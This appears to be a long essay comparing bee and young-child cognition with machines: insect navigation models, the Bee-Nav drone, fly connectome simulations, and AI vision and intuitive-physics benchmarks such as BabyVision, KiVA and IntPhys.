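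Wild bumblebees seem to pay attention to relations between objects even without training. In an experiment by Martin-Ordas, which *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* summarises, bees found sugar on one of two objects and then searched a second pair for the corresponding one. When one object in the second pair matched the rewarded object's position and the other matched its appearance, the bees tended to choose by position. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* interprets this as a preference for relations over objects, similar to earlier findings in nonhuman primates.

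A habit of returning to the same side would produce similar choices. The preference also depends on the layout. In *Relational reasoning in wild bumblebees revisited*, bees matched by the objects themselves when the two sets were farther apart. The findings are good evidence that bees can use similarity between objects or between relations, but weaker evidence that they reason about relations as such.

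### Number

According to Smithsonian magazine, earlier studies have suggested that bees can do simple mathematics and understand zero, among other abilities. Geometry complicates claims about number.

Suppose a bee learns to choose a card with four dots over a card with two. If all the dots are the same size, the bee could be choosing the card with more black on it. The experimenter can shrink the four dots to make either the total black area or the total length of edge the same on both cards, but not both. If the two dots have a radius of 10 millimetres, four dots with a radius of about 7.1 millimetres cover the same area, but their edges total about 178 millimetres, 41% more than the 126 millimetres on the other card. If the experimenter makes the edges equal instead, the card with four dots has only half as much black.

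A bee could pass many tests of number by preferring the busier picture. To exclude this, an experimenter has to vary area, edge and spacing so that none of them consistently predicts the right answer, and then test with new cards. If only the area is equal, success shows that bees can tell the pictures apart, but not whether they count. Even real counting may be simple, because a bee that looks at dots one at a time needs only a running total and a remembered total to compare it with.

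### Learning from other bees

Bees also learn from one another, and researchers have had more success separating the possible explanations for this. Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched three times as a trained bee moved a ball to the centre of a platform for a reward. The trained bee always moved the farthest ball, because the nearer ones had been fixed in place during its training. When later tested alone, the observers moved the nearest ball, and in another test they used a ball of a different colour. So they weren't copying the demonstrator's exact movements or returning to the ball it had used. They had learned that a ball in the centre brings a reward, and they took a shorter way to get it there.

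Watching another bee can also help in simpler ways. A bee that already associates other bees with food may come to like whatever they are standing on, a process psychologists call second-order conditioning. It then goes there and works out the rest by trial and error. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* gives this kind of explanation for how string pulling spreads. One of the paper's videos shows a bee that has just watched a skilled one. It tries to reach under the table, pushes the string from side to side and walks away. About two minutes later it pulls the string, gets the flower partway out, lets go, then comes back and pulls until the flower is free. *Bumblebee social learning outcomes correlate with their flower-facing behaviour* (Lu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2024) also links what bees learn from others to how they orient themselves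 towards flowers.

Bees can sometimes solve a puzzle by trial and error alone. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (2023), Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues gave colonies a box that bees could open in two ways. In colonies with a trained demonstrator, its method spread to the other bees. Some bees in colonies without one also opened the box, but they were significantly less proficient.

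Bridges and colleagues then built a box meant to be too hard for a bee to work out alone. They based the design on a test in which cockatoos had to open five locks in order and got nothing until they had opened the last. The bees' box took two steps to open. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) reports that bumblebees learned to open it from trained bees but did not manage it on their own.

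This rules out independent discovery, at least within the time the bees had. "Too complex to innovate alone" is a stronger claim, because a bee that fails for some days might succeed given more time. The result doesn't rule out association either. A bee that sees another take the first step and then feed could learn to treat that step as a sign of food, even though the step alone brings none. That would still be impressive learning for a bee, and a machine would have to match it.

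### What a machine would have to show

To match Bhambore's bees under the experience standard, a machine would get only some encounters with a flower and a ball, then one 15-minute trial. A robot that succeeded 65% of the time would not have clearly done worse than the bees, because with samples of 22 and 30 bees, the true success rates could reasonably be anywhere from a little over half to nearly nine in ten. The abilities below are ordered from best to least supported.

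1. Learn from a little experience which colour or smell leads to food. The evidence is very strong, since nearly all these experiments depend on it.
2. Learn to choose whatever matches a sample, then do so with new patterns and through another sense. The evidence for the behaviour is strong, and a machine would be free to use a simple familiarity signal.
3. Pick up a one-step trick by watching, and change it when there is an easier way. Bees have done the first part with strings, boxes and balls, so the evidence for it is strong. The evidence for the second part is good but comes mainly from the ball experiment.
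4. Learn a two-step task from a demonstrator when the first step brings no reward. There is good evidence that bees do this, but less that they could never discover the solution alone.
5. Take an object to a remembered place that is out of sight, and use it there in a way that nobody taught. The evidence is fairly good. It would be stronger if 20 or more of the 30 bees turned out to have chosen correctly at the first attempt, and considerably weaker if only 16 did.
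6. Use the relation between objects, without training, when their appearance points the other way. The evidence is moderate, because the preference changes with the distance between the sets.
7. Judge how many things there are, independently of area, edge and spacing. This is unsettled, and a machine that chose the busier picture would pass some of the same tests.
8. Understand why a ball helps, well enough to reject an object that would not. The evidence is weak, and no critic can yet hold a machine to this standard on the strength of what bees have done.

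## Building machines that do what a bee does

Honeybees can find their way home from flowers up to several kilometres away. Researchers have modelled this navigation with equations and robots more fully than any other part of bee cognition.

### Adding up the way home

Bees rely partly on path integration, which means keeping track of the direction and distance to home by adding up one's own movements. A bee gets its direction from the light of the sky and its speed from optic flow, the rate at which the scene streams past its eyes. If its movements so far are m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₙ, each with a length and a direction, its home vector is:

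h = −(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

The minus sign is there because the way home is the reverse of the total movement. Suppose that a bee leaves the hive and flies three legs:

- 100 metres east
- 80 metres north
- 40 metres west

The bee is now 60 metres east and 80 metres north of the hive, so its home vector is 60 metres west and 80 metres south. That vector is √(60² + 80²) = 100 metres long and points about 37 degrees west of due south. The bee has flown 220 metres, but it can fly the 100 metres straight home using only the running total, without remembering its route.

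So claim 2, that no equations describe such cognition, is false for at least this ability. This doesn't settle whether a sum like this is relevant to a theory of thought.

### How an insect brain could do the sum

A bee's neurons must represent the running total without map coordinates. In *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) recorded from single neurons in bees and found that neurons carrying compass and speed information meet in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. They also used an electron microscope to identify cells that could keep the total, and proposed a complete circuit for path integration and steering.

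Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, set out the equations of this circuit. It has 16 integrator cells, two for each of eight compass directions. A slightly simplified version shows how they work. Whenever the bee moves, each cell adds the distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the cell's own direction and the reverse of the movement. On the flight above, the south-west cell gains 70.7 on the first leg and 56.6 on the second, then loses 28.3 on the third, which leaves it at 99. The totals for all eight directions are:

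| Cell's direction | Total after the flight |
|---|---|
| North | −80 |
| North-east | −99 |
| East | −60 |
| South-east | 14 |
| South | 80 |
| South-west | 99 |
| West | 60 |
| North-west | −14 |

If we plot these numbers around the compass, they lie on a smooth wave. The wave's height is 100, the distance home in metres, and it peaks at 37 degrees west of south, the direction home. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so we can read the numbers as rises and falls from a resting rate.

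To steer, other cells compare the wave with the bee's current heading, shifted slightly left and slightly right, and the bee turns towards the side that fits better. The wave flattens as the bee approaches home. Once it is flat, the circuit no longer gives a direction, and the simulated insect starts to wander around the spot, much as a real one searches for its nest.

Bees can also fly back to feeding places and take new shortcuts between them. Le Moël and colleagues showed that the circuit could do both if it had an extra neuron for each place, which stored the wave when the bee arrived there and later subtracted it. Suppose one flower patch is where the example flight ended, 60 metres east and 80 metres north of the hive, and another is 30 metres west and 80 metres north. A bee at the first patch that recalls the second gets the difference between them, 90 metres due west, though it has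 never flown that way. The simulated insects took such shortcuts, but the researchers make clear that the extra neurons are hypothetical.

The best evidence that insect brains do this kind of arithmetic comes from fruit flies. In *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) held flies in place inside a cylinder of lights and recorded their neurons while moving dots simulated flight in various directions. A fly doesn't always travel the way it faces, since wind can push it sideways. To track its direction of travel, its brain has to combine its heading with its movement relative to its body.

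It does so with four groups of neurons. Each group has a wave of activity that represents movement in one of four diagonal directions: front-left, front-right, back-left and back-right. Suppose a fly faces north while the wind carries it due east at 1 metre per second. Front-right is then north-east, and back-right is south-east. In an idealised version of the circuit, the front-right and back-right groups each register about 0.71 and the two left groups register 0. Adding 0.71 north-east to 0.71 south-east gives 1 due east. Two groups would be enough if each could signal a negative amount, but these neurons pass on only positive signals, according to *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain*, so the circuit needs four.

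Lyu and colleagues measured the sizes of the four waves, added the waves together and predicted where activity should peak in the next group of cells. The prediction used no adjustable numbers and closely matched the recordings. When the team silenced the neurons that track heading, the travel signal remained but no longer followed the landmark outside. Lu, Behbahani and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, located the same conversion in the same part of the fly brain. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, described a fly circuit that compares heading with a goal direction and produces a signal to turn, the kind of steering Stone's model requires.

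All this is strong evidence for vector addition, but the recordings are from flies, and direction of travel is only one input to a home vector. In bees, the cells that would keep the running total have not been confirmed, though there are candidates. It is also unclear how such cells would store the total. An insect has to update it with every movement, yet can remember it for hours, and the usual accounts of memory don't explain how one store could do both.

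### A drone that learns its surroundings

Path integration has a well-known weakness. Each measurement of speed and direction is slightly wrong, nothing corrects the total, and the errors build up. Honeybees deal with this by also learning what the surroundings of the hive look like, on one or more short flights before they first go far. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, gave a small drone the same combination, which they call Bee-Nav. It works in five steps:

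1. The drone makes a learning flight in widening loops around its starting point, out to about 2.5 metres in a small arena and 6.3 metres outdoors. At each of 36 or so points, it takes a panoramic picture and labels it with the home vector that path integration gives at that moment.
2. A computer trains a neural network to produce the right home vector for each picture. No person labels anything, and the drone doesn't use satellite positioning to navigate.
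3. The drone flies off along a set course, adding up its movements with a downward-facing optical sensor, a laser that measures height and a gyroscope.
4. It turns round and flies straight to where path integration puts home.
5. It then switches to the network. It takes a picture, turns in the direction the network gives, moves a short way and takes another. The farther off home seems to be, the longer the step. In calm conditions, an estimate of 5 metres gives a step of 0.13 × 5 + 0.1 = 0.75 metres.

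The last step can tolerate large errors in direction. If the direction is wrong by 40 degrees, a short step still brings the drone closer to home by about 77% of the step's length, because the cosine of 40 degrees is 0.77. Only errors above 90 degrees take it farther away. In the small arena, most errors were below 40 degrees.

Bee-Nav's smaller network has 868 weights and takes up 3.4 kilobytes, and the larger has 10,820 weights and takes up 42.3 kilobytes. Detailed maps of even modest areas usually take up hundreds of megabytes. However, a robot with such a map can plan a route to any place on it, while Bee-Nav can guide it to only one place.

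In networks this small, researchers can sometimes see what training has produced. In their supplement, Ou and colleagues trained a network with just six weights in a simplified world that had one landmark, 3 metres east and 3 metres north of home. The simulated robot had a compass and could see how far away the landmark was in each direction. The trained weights amounted to the rule "subtract 3 from each number in the landmark's position relative to you". A robot 5 metres east and 1 metre north of home sees the landmark 2 metres to the west and 2 metres to the north, or (−2, 2). Subtracting 3 from each number gives (−5, −1), so home is 5 metres west and 1 metre south. The rule is correct everywhere, including places the robot never visited during training.

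A robot without a compass cannot work out its position from one landmark, because it can tell how far away the landmark is but not which side of it the robot is on. Two landmarks that it can tell apart solve the problem, since the line from one to the other gives a fixed direction. The networks on the real drone had to extract all this from images, and nobody has found such a simple rule in their weights.

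### How well it flew

In an arena 10 metres square, the drone got to within half a metre of home in all 48 tests of the visual step alone. On complete trips of 30 to 110 metres, indoors and outdoors, it succeeded all 17 times with the smaller network.

Trips of 200 to 600 metres over a large open field were harder. The smaller network wasn't accurate enough there, so the researchers used the larger one. They also placed an orange pole and two other large objects near home, because the field had no landmarks close by. The drone succeeded on seven of ten flights: four out of five in light wind, two out of four in strong wind, and the single 600-metre flight. With only ten flights, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

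The wind caused trouble mainly by distorting the camera's pictures. To hold its position in strong wind, the drone had to lean by up to 30 degrees, which bent the horizon in its panoramic pictures into a wave. Software straightened the pictures imperfectly, and sun glare made things worse. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published, an anonymous referee noted that the failures seemed to happen after path integration had brought the drone back into the area it had learned, so the weak point was recognising the surroundings rather than the long flight.

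The drone flew 600 metres outward on a winding course, then returned along an almost straight path of about 150 metres. The same referee objected to presenting the direct return as an achievement, because any working path integration turns a winding route into a straight line home. The harder part is reaching the right half-metre at the end. The drone did not recognise home or land on it by sight. The researchers stopped each test once the drone was close enough, whereas a bee has to find the hive entrance.

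### How drift limits the range

The drone can get home only if path integration brings it back to or near the area it has learned. Ou and colleagues estimated how large this area must be by simulating 1,000 three-minute search flights. With errors like their own drone's, a learned circle covering 3.84% of the total flight area was large enough to include 99% of the returns. Over the range of errors they consider realistic, the required share ranges from roughly 0.25% to 10%.

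These percentages refer to area, so they understate the distance involved. The square root of 0.0384 is about 0.2, so the learned circle has to reach about a fifth as far from home as the flights do.

The drone's own drift shows why. After 100 seconds, its heading is wrong by 5.1 degrees on average. Suppose that it starts for home with exactly that error and no other, from a distance of *D* metres. It flies the right distance in a slightly wrong direction and misses home by:

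2 × *D* × sin(2.55°) ≈ 0.089 × *D*

From 100 metres away, the machine misses home by 8.9 metres, just inside a learned circle with a radius of 10 metres. From 112 metres it reaches only the edge of the circle, and from 200 metres it misses by nearly 18 metres. Heading error also grows with flying time. In the researchers' error model, heading drifts like a random walk, so quadrupling the flying time doubles the typical error, and the same circle is then large enough only for returns of up to 56 metres. Distance errors matter much less, adding 0.88 metres per 100 metres flown.

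A larger circle would extend the range, but doubling the range requires doubling the radius, which means learning four times the area. On the 600-metre flight, the drone exceeded the calculated range, returning from about 150 metres with a 10-metre circle. Its drift may have been below average, or the network may have worked outside the circle, as it did in some simulated forests at up to two and a half times the radius.

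A compass is a better remedy because it stops the heading error from building up. In a calculation using figures from an earlier robot that had a compass, the share of the area to be learned fell to 0.24%. Bees also get a compass from the light of the sky, but the researchers roughly estimate their share at 3.4%, close to the drone's, and that of desert ants at 7.6%. If these estimates are about right, present robots already match bees at path integration over these distances, and do better with a compass.

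### What the referees doubted

One referee in the *Peer Review File* called the method "interesting but not strikingly original", because the same group had published the basic idea with simulations in 2024. The referee saw the advance as making it work on a real drone. The criticism of the paper's novelty is fair, but it hardly matters for claim 1, which is about whether machines can do such things.

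The referee also complained that readers had to search the paper's methods to discover that a laptop had trained the network after the learning flight. In response, the researchers added tests in which the drone's own small computer did the training, sometimes during flight. All of these tests succeeded in the small arena, though training on the laptop gave the shortest paths home. For the longer trips, the researchers trained the network on the laptop.

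By the experience standard, where the computing happens is less important than how much the drone has to see. The drone does well by this standard, because one learning flight was enough, and bees make one or several. Its software rotates each panorama through 360 angles and makes a second copy of each with altered brightness and contrast, which turns 36 pictures into nearly 26,000 training examples. The drone has still been to only 36 places, so the copies don't count as extra experience. But the engineers have built in the knowledge that turning on the spot doesn't change where home is, and evolution may have built something similar into bees.

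The second referee had more serious doubts, and even after the revisions found the account of which surroundings the method can handle "somewhat underwhelming" and not rigorous enough. The researchers also expect the method to struggle in long office corridors where many places look alike, and in wide open terrain. Six test conditions and a few simulated forests are a good start toward meeting the variation standard, but they don't show that the drone could find its way around the range of places where bees live.

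### Learning in the mushroom body

Bee-Nav copies the bee's division of labour between path integration and remembered views, but it learns the views differently from a bee. Insects do much of this learning in the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures whose many small neurons are called Kenyon cells. In *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects*, 81 visual inputs feed 4,000 Kenyon cells, which feed a single output neuron that signals how new a view is.

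Models of this type learn quickly because each Kenyon cell receives only a few inputs, so each view makes a small and distinctive set of cells fire. When the insect is somewhere worth remembering, the connections from those cells to the output neuron weaken. When it sees that view again, the output neuron barely responds, which marks the view as familiar. Other views activate mostly different cells, so learning one view has very little effect on the others. The insect can then head home by turning towards whatever looks most familiar.

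The same model combines this memory with path integration, as Bee-Nav does, but its parts are meant to correspond to an insect's neurons. However, its list of components has only "No data" where it would name the insect neurons that match the cells combining the two sources of guidance.

A different group has already put a 9-kilobyte mushroom-body network on a robot, which found its way home outdoors from as far as 18 metres, although it used satellite positioning to learn. When Bee-Nav's developers tried a version of that network in their simulated forests, it did badly. They then compared the networks at recognising handwritten digits, a standard exercise in machine learning. The mushroom-body network got 47% right with 5,000 Kenyon cells and 52% with 20,000, while the two Bee-Nav networks, which are less like a bee's brain, got 80% and 96%. The developers, who describe these tests in the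 *Peer Review File*, had a competing method and limited time to adapt the mushroom-body network. They accept that the real mushroom body has feedback connections and other features that the model leaves out.

Mushroom-body models can also learn tasks that look more like thinking. In 2018, Alex Cope and colleagues modelled the honeybee's mushroom bodies and some neighbouring connections, and tested the model on the sameness and difference tasks that Giurfa's bees learned in the Y-shaped maze. The model learned both at rates similar to those of real bees.

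The model has no part that compares two pictures. Kenyon cells that have just responded to a pattern respond less when it appears again, so a repeated pattern produces less total activity than a new one. The model learns to approach when the total is low if matching is rewarded, or when it is high if choosing the odd one out is rewarded. Since the total doesn't depend on the particular pattern, the rule also works for patterns the model has not encountered before.

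The model shows that a familiarity signal of this kind would be enough to explain the bees' success, but not that bees use one.

Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka did something similar for number with a simulated network of four neurons. If a bee flies close to a card and inspects the dots one at a time, each dot produces a rise and fall in brightness, and a network that adds up these changes can tell larger numbers from smaller ones. The flight makes the task much easier by turning a picture into a sequence of pulses. The four neurons didn't have to produce that flight or decide what to inspect, but a machine that judged number as a whole bee does would have to do both. The network shows that counting can be simple, though bees may do it differently.

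### Simulating a fly from its wiring diagram

All these models contain guesses about which neurons connect to which. Another approach is to map the connections first. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A honeybee has about six times as many neurons.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simulation in the same year. Every simulated neuron followed the same rule. It added up its inputs, let the total leak away over time, and fired when the total passed a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the chemical that a neuron probably releases determined whether it excited or inhibited others. The team did not train the simulation on examples of behaviour.

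When the team switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the ones that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The simulation also identified neurons in between that should matter for feeding, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of these predictions. The team had similar success with the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

The results are impressive for such a crude model, but feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, in which a signal passes through relatively few steps from the senses to the muscles. The simulated fly did not learn anything, so it bears on claim 1 only indirectly, by showing how much behaviour a wiring diagram can explain.

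The work on travelling direction illustrates what such a diagram can and can't supply. Lyu and colleagues used an earlier map of part of the fly brain to get the angles between the four waves and the number of synapses from each group, and their prediction again agreed with the recordings. But some cells received inputs at both ends. The researchers had to assume that the inputs at the end with more synapses had the greater effect, which a count of synapses suggests but doesn't prove.

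A wiring diagram also contains little information about what a neuron does with its inputs. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* describes fly neurons that can reverse a vector using calcium spikes, electrical events that depend on the cell's own properties and not on its connections. Shiu's single rule for all neurons leaves out these spikes, as well as hunger, the slow chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave, and the changes in synapses that store memories. The diagram records one animal at one moment, so it does not show how later learning would have changed that animal's synapses.

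### Which abilities machines have matched

The table compares these systems with the abilities of bees. "Not attempted" means only that none of the systems above was used to attempt that ability. A match in simulation is weaker than a match in a robot.

| What bees do | Have machines matched it? | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the way home | Matched | Drones do about as well as the rough estimate for honeybees, but over hundreds of metres, not kilometres |
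| Recognise the surroundings of home after a short learning flight | In part | Ou and colleagues' drone succeeded on every short trip and seven of ten long ones, with a single home and trouble in wind and glare |
| Take new shortcuts between feeding places | In part | Le Moël and colleagues' circuit does it in simulation, with hypothetical neurons |
| Learn which colour or smell brings food | Matched in simulation | Cope and colleagues' model learns at about the rate of real bees |
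| Match a sample, then do so with new patterns | Matched in simulation | The same model does it with a familiarity signal |
| Judge how many things there are | In part | Vasas and Chittka's four neurons do it if something else supplies the inspection flight |
| Learn a trick by watching another bee | Not attempted | |
| Learn a two-step task whose first step brings no reward | Not attempted | |
| Take an object to a hidden place and use it there | Not attempted | |

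No system here combines these abilities in one body. The drone can get home but doesn't learn about flowers, and Cope's model learns about patterns but has no body. *I2Bot*, a tool for simulating insect navigation, takes a small step towards combining such abilities by connecting a central complex model to the legs of a simulated ant, which then forages and walks home.

Putting the separate programs on one drone would not be enough either. A bee that learns where the sugar is has to store the place as a vector, fly there in the wind, recognise the flower from a new angle and decide when to try elsewhere. Each of these abilities has to work with the imperfect output of the others. Bhambore's bees combined abilities in this way on a small scale in the barrier test, and a robot that could do the same after as little practice would be much stronger evidence against claim 1 than any row of the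 table.

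## Testing machines on what young children can do

Psychologists test young children with pictures, short scenes and simple devices, and researchers can give machines versions of many of these tests. Whether the results support an argument about toddlers depends on how old the children were. A toddler is roughly a child between one and three, but some of the best-known experiments involved babies of a few months, and others involved children of four or five.

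### Seeing without words

To find out how well language models see, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, gave them 388 picture puzzles that need very little language or knowledge. The puzzles cover four kinds of skill:

- telling similar things apart, such as finding the odd one out in a grid of 49 tigers
- following a line through a tangle or a path through a maze
- working out shapes in three dimensions, such as counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden
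- spotting a pattern, such as a shape that turns a little further in each picture

The name is slightly misleading. No infants took the test, and the researchers drew their ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development.

Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Of the 388 puzzles, 135 were multiple choice. If each of those had four options, guessing would get about 34 right, or 9% of the whole test, which is not far below Claude's score.

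The comparison with children is much smaller. Eighty children from one school, twenty each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, had 45 minutes to do a selection of 20 puzzles. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives average scores of about 40% for the three-year-olds, 65% for the six-year-olds and 88% for the twelve-year-olds. On the same puzzles, Gemini got about 45% and GPT-5.2 about 20%.

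With only 20 puzzles, each one is worth five percentage points. Gemini solved about one more puzzle than the average three-year-old and about four fewer than the average six-year-old. The other models did worse than the three-year-olds, who are at the upper end of the toddler age range. The three-year-olds got only about 8 out of 20, so they evidently found the puzzles hard, although Chen and colleagues write that models fail at tasks that even three-year-olds "can solve effortlessly".

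### Why the models misread pictures

In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each line's path in words, switched to the wrong line where two crossed, and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. In another, it had to find the piece that fitted a gap in a honeycomb. It described each piece as having a "shoulder" or a "narrow neck" and chose the wrong one.

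Chen and colleagues attribute such mistakes to what they call a verbalization bottleneck. In their view, the models turn a picture into something like language before they reason about it, so they can keep "a red car on a road" but lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. People seem to work differently. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko has found that the language regions of the brain show little or no activity while people solve a Sudoku, according to a 2025 article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

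The explanation fits the mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish between two places where detail could get lost. Typically, the software cuts a picture into small squares, and a network called an encoder turns each square into a list of numbers, which the language model receives alongside the words of the question. These numbers could record a curve quite precisely without describing it in words. The encoder may leave the curve out, in which case the model cannot recover it by reasoning, or the model may receive the curve in the numbers and lose it while writing out its reasoning. Gemini's written reasoning looks much the same in both cases.

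Chen and colleagues tried two things that help a little to separate these possibilities. First, they gave a small model extra training by trial and error. It made ten attempts at each of 1,400 new puzzles, and the training made the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The model's score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and mazes fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning in words does not help with this kind of tracking because it is the hardest skill to put into words. A lossy encoder would explain the result equally well, and a drop this small could be chance.

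The second was to change the answer format. A child who sees the odd tiger can point to it, while a model has to name its row and column. The researchers therefore gave 280 of the puzzles to programs that generate images and had them mark the answer on the picture. The best program got 18.3%, and none of the three programs they scored solved any of the mazes. Gemini, answering in words, solved 30% of the mazes in the original test. This is only a loose comparison because the programs and the scoring were different, and a program might find the way through a maze but draw it badly. Still, the result gives no evidence that the models can solve the puzzles and only fail to put the answers into words.

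The scores have risen quickly since January. Alibaba's Qwen team reports these results for its own recent models and for Claude Opus 4.6, beside their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | BabyVision | BabyVision with "CI" | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | 90.3% |
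| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

"CI" presumably stands for code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run programs while answering a question. A short program can solve a maze by marking the entrance, then every open spot next to a marked one, and so on until it reaches the exit. It never loses the path at a crossing. By the result standard, a model that uses such a program has solved the maze, but its score is a weaker measure of how well the model itself sees.

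The two Qwen models with 27 billion weights make the most useful comparison. The newer one, Qwen3.8, scores barely higher than Qwen3.5 on science questions but more than twice as high on BabyVision, even without CI, so its better vision didn't come simply from being better at everything. Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5, so training appears to have improved vision a good deal without a new design. Chen and colleagues had thought that progress might require architectures that preserve visual information throughout the reasoning process.

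These figures come from the developer, Qwen, which may have trained its models on very similar puzzles, since the test's puzzles have been public since January. The 85.6% is not comparable with the twelve-year-olds' 88%, because the children did only 20 of the 388 puzzles and nobody knows how they would have done on the rest. Adults still score higher on the full test, but the gap has shrunk from 44 points to under 9 for a model that can use CI.

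BabyVision also bears on claim 1 less directly than its name suggests, because it measures perception, and a system could see well without learning anything from what it saw.

### Carrying a change over to a new picture

Visual analogies come closer to learning, because the solver has to work out a rule from one example and apply it to something else. In 2024, Eunice Yiu and colleagues introduced KiVA (Kid-inspired Visual Analogies) and used it to test children aged three to five, adults and models.

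Suppose that one pair of pictures shows two toy cars becoming three. The next picture shows four balls, and the solver has to choose what they should become. If the rule is "add one", the answer is five balls. A solver that took the rule to be "make it three" would choose three. The changes in KiVA involve colour, size, number, rotation or reflection, and each puzzle has three stages:

1. What changed? (the number)
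2. How did it change? (one more)
3. What would the same change do to a new object? (four balls become five)

The four models were usually good at the first stage but did worse at the second and third. The children did much better than the models at all three. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model, did better with colour and size than with number, rotation and reflection.

Splitting the task up like this helps to locate the failure. A model that can't identify what changed may not have seen the change, whereas a mistake made after correctly answering "the number" looks more like a failure of reasoning. That later mistake could still be visual, though, because the second stage requires finer discrimination. It is easier to see that a toy has turned than whether it has turned by 90 degrees or 180. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model the same puzzles in words, such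 as "a car facing left now faces up". If it then did well, the problem would be in reading the pictures.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. BabyVision tested newer ones on puzzles that included rotated and mirrored patterns. In January 2026, the best score on rotation was 70%, from ByteDance's Doubao-1.8, and the best on mirroring was 50%. Adults scored 100% and 88.9%. The puzzles differ from KiVA's, and no separate scores for three-year-olds are available, so the results show only that the weakness persisted in models from late 2025.

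One of Gemini's mistakes there closely resembles a failure on the children's task. It was given a row of octagons with coloured segments and had to choose the next one. It tracked the brown segments round the octagon and predicted their next position, but missed the structural change that linked the pictures. Beger and colleagues found the same tendency in the rules that models gave for grid puzzles.

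### Expecting hidden objects to stay put

Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event. In a violation-of-expectation test, researchers treat a stronger reaction to an impossible event than to a possible one as evidence of what the infant expects.

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published a famous experiment in 1985. Five-month-old infants watched a screen swing back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hiding the box, and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen went all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

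The design is clever because the impossible event contained the movement that the infants had already grown bored with. If they only liked new movements, they should have looked longer when the screen stopped early. A control experiment, with the box beside the screen and out of its way, supported the view that the infants were reacting to the hidden box. Critics reply that infants sometimes prefer a familiar sight to a new one, which could also make them look longer at the full swing. Chen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about infants of three to four months, but the infants in it were five months old. Baillargeon later reported the same effect in some infants of three and a half months.

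Researchers can measure a machine's surprise directly, without relying on how long it looks at something. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues did this with V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. One part of the network turns the video into lists of numbers that summarise its content, and another part predicts these numbers, rather than every pixel, for whatever is hidden. Surprise is the difference between the prediction and what actually follows.

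One of those numbers might be 1 when a ball is in view and 0 when it isn't. A ball rolls behind a wall, and the network predicts 0.9 for the moment it should come out the other side. The surprise is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the ball appears and 0.9 if it doesn't. The real lists are long, and their numbers rarely have such a clear meaning, but the comparison works the same way.

The researchers showed the network, V-JEPA, pairs of nearly identical videos, one of which showed an impossible event. The network was right if its surprise was greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on one set of pairs, IntPhys, but only 62% on another, InfLevel. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that judged the videos in words, scored closer to chance.

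This is quite good evidence that a network can learn some of infants' expectations without having them built in. According to Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis, people are born with systems for representing objects, space, numbers and other agents. V-JEPA makes it harder to argue that a learner *must* start with such a system for objects. But a baby may still start with one, since two learners can arrive at the same expectation in different ways.

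The score is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Each impossible video is paired with a nearly identical possible one, so the network's measured surprise only has to be slightly higher for the impossible video. A robot in a kitchen would have to detect an impossible event without a possible version to compare it with.

The answer format matters here because the researchers measured V-JEPA's surprise inside the network, while the language models had to put a judgement into words. Some of the language models' poor results could therefore come from having to report what they had registered. Infants also benefit from a wordless test, since no five-month-old could explain the drawbridge.

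In June 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2, a harder version with more complex and realistic computer-generated scenes. It tests whether a model expects objects to go on existing, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. Most models scored at about chance, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA's 98% on the first IntPhys therefore meets the result standard but is weak evidence about whether the model meets the variation standard. Because the people tested were adults, the new test does not show how far the models of mid-2025 were behind a baby.

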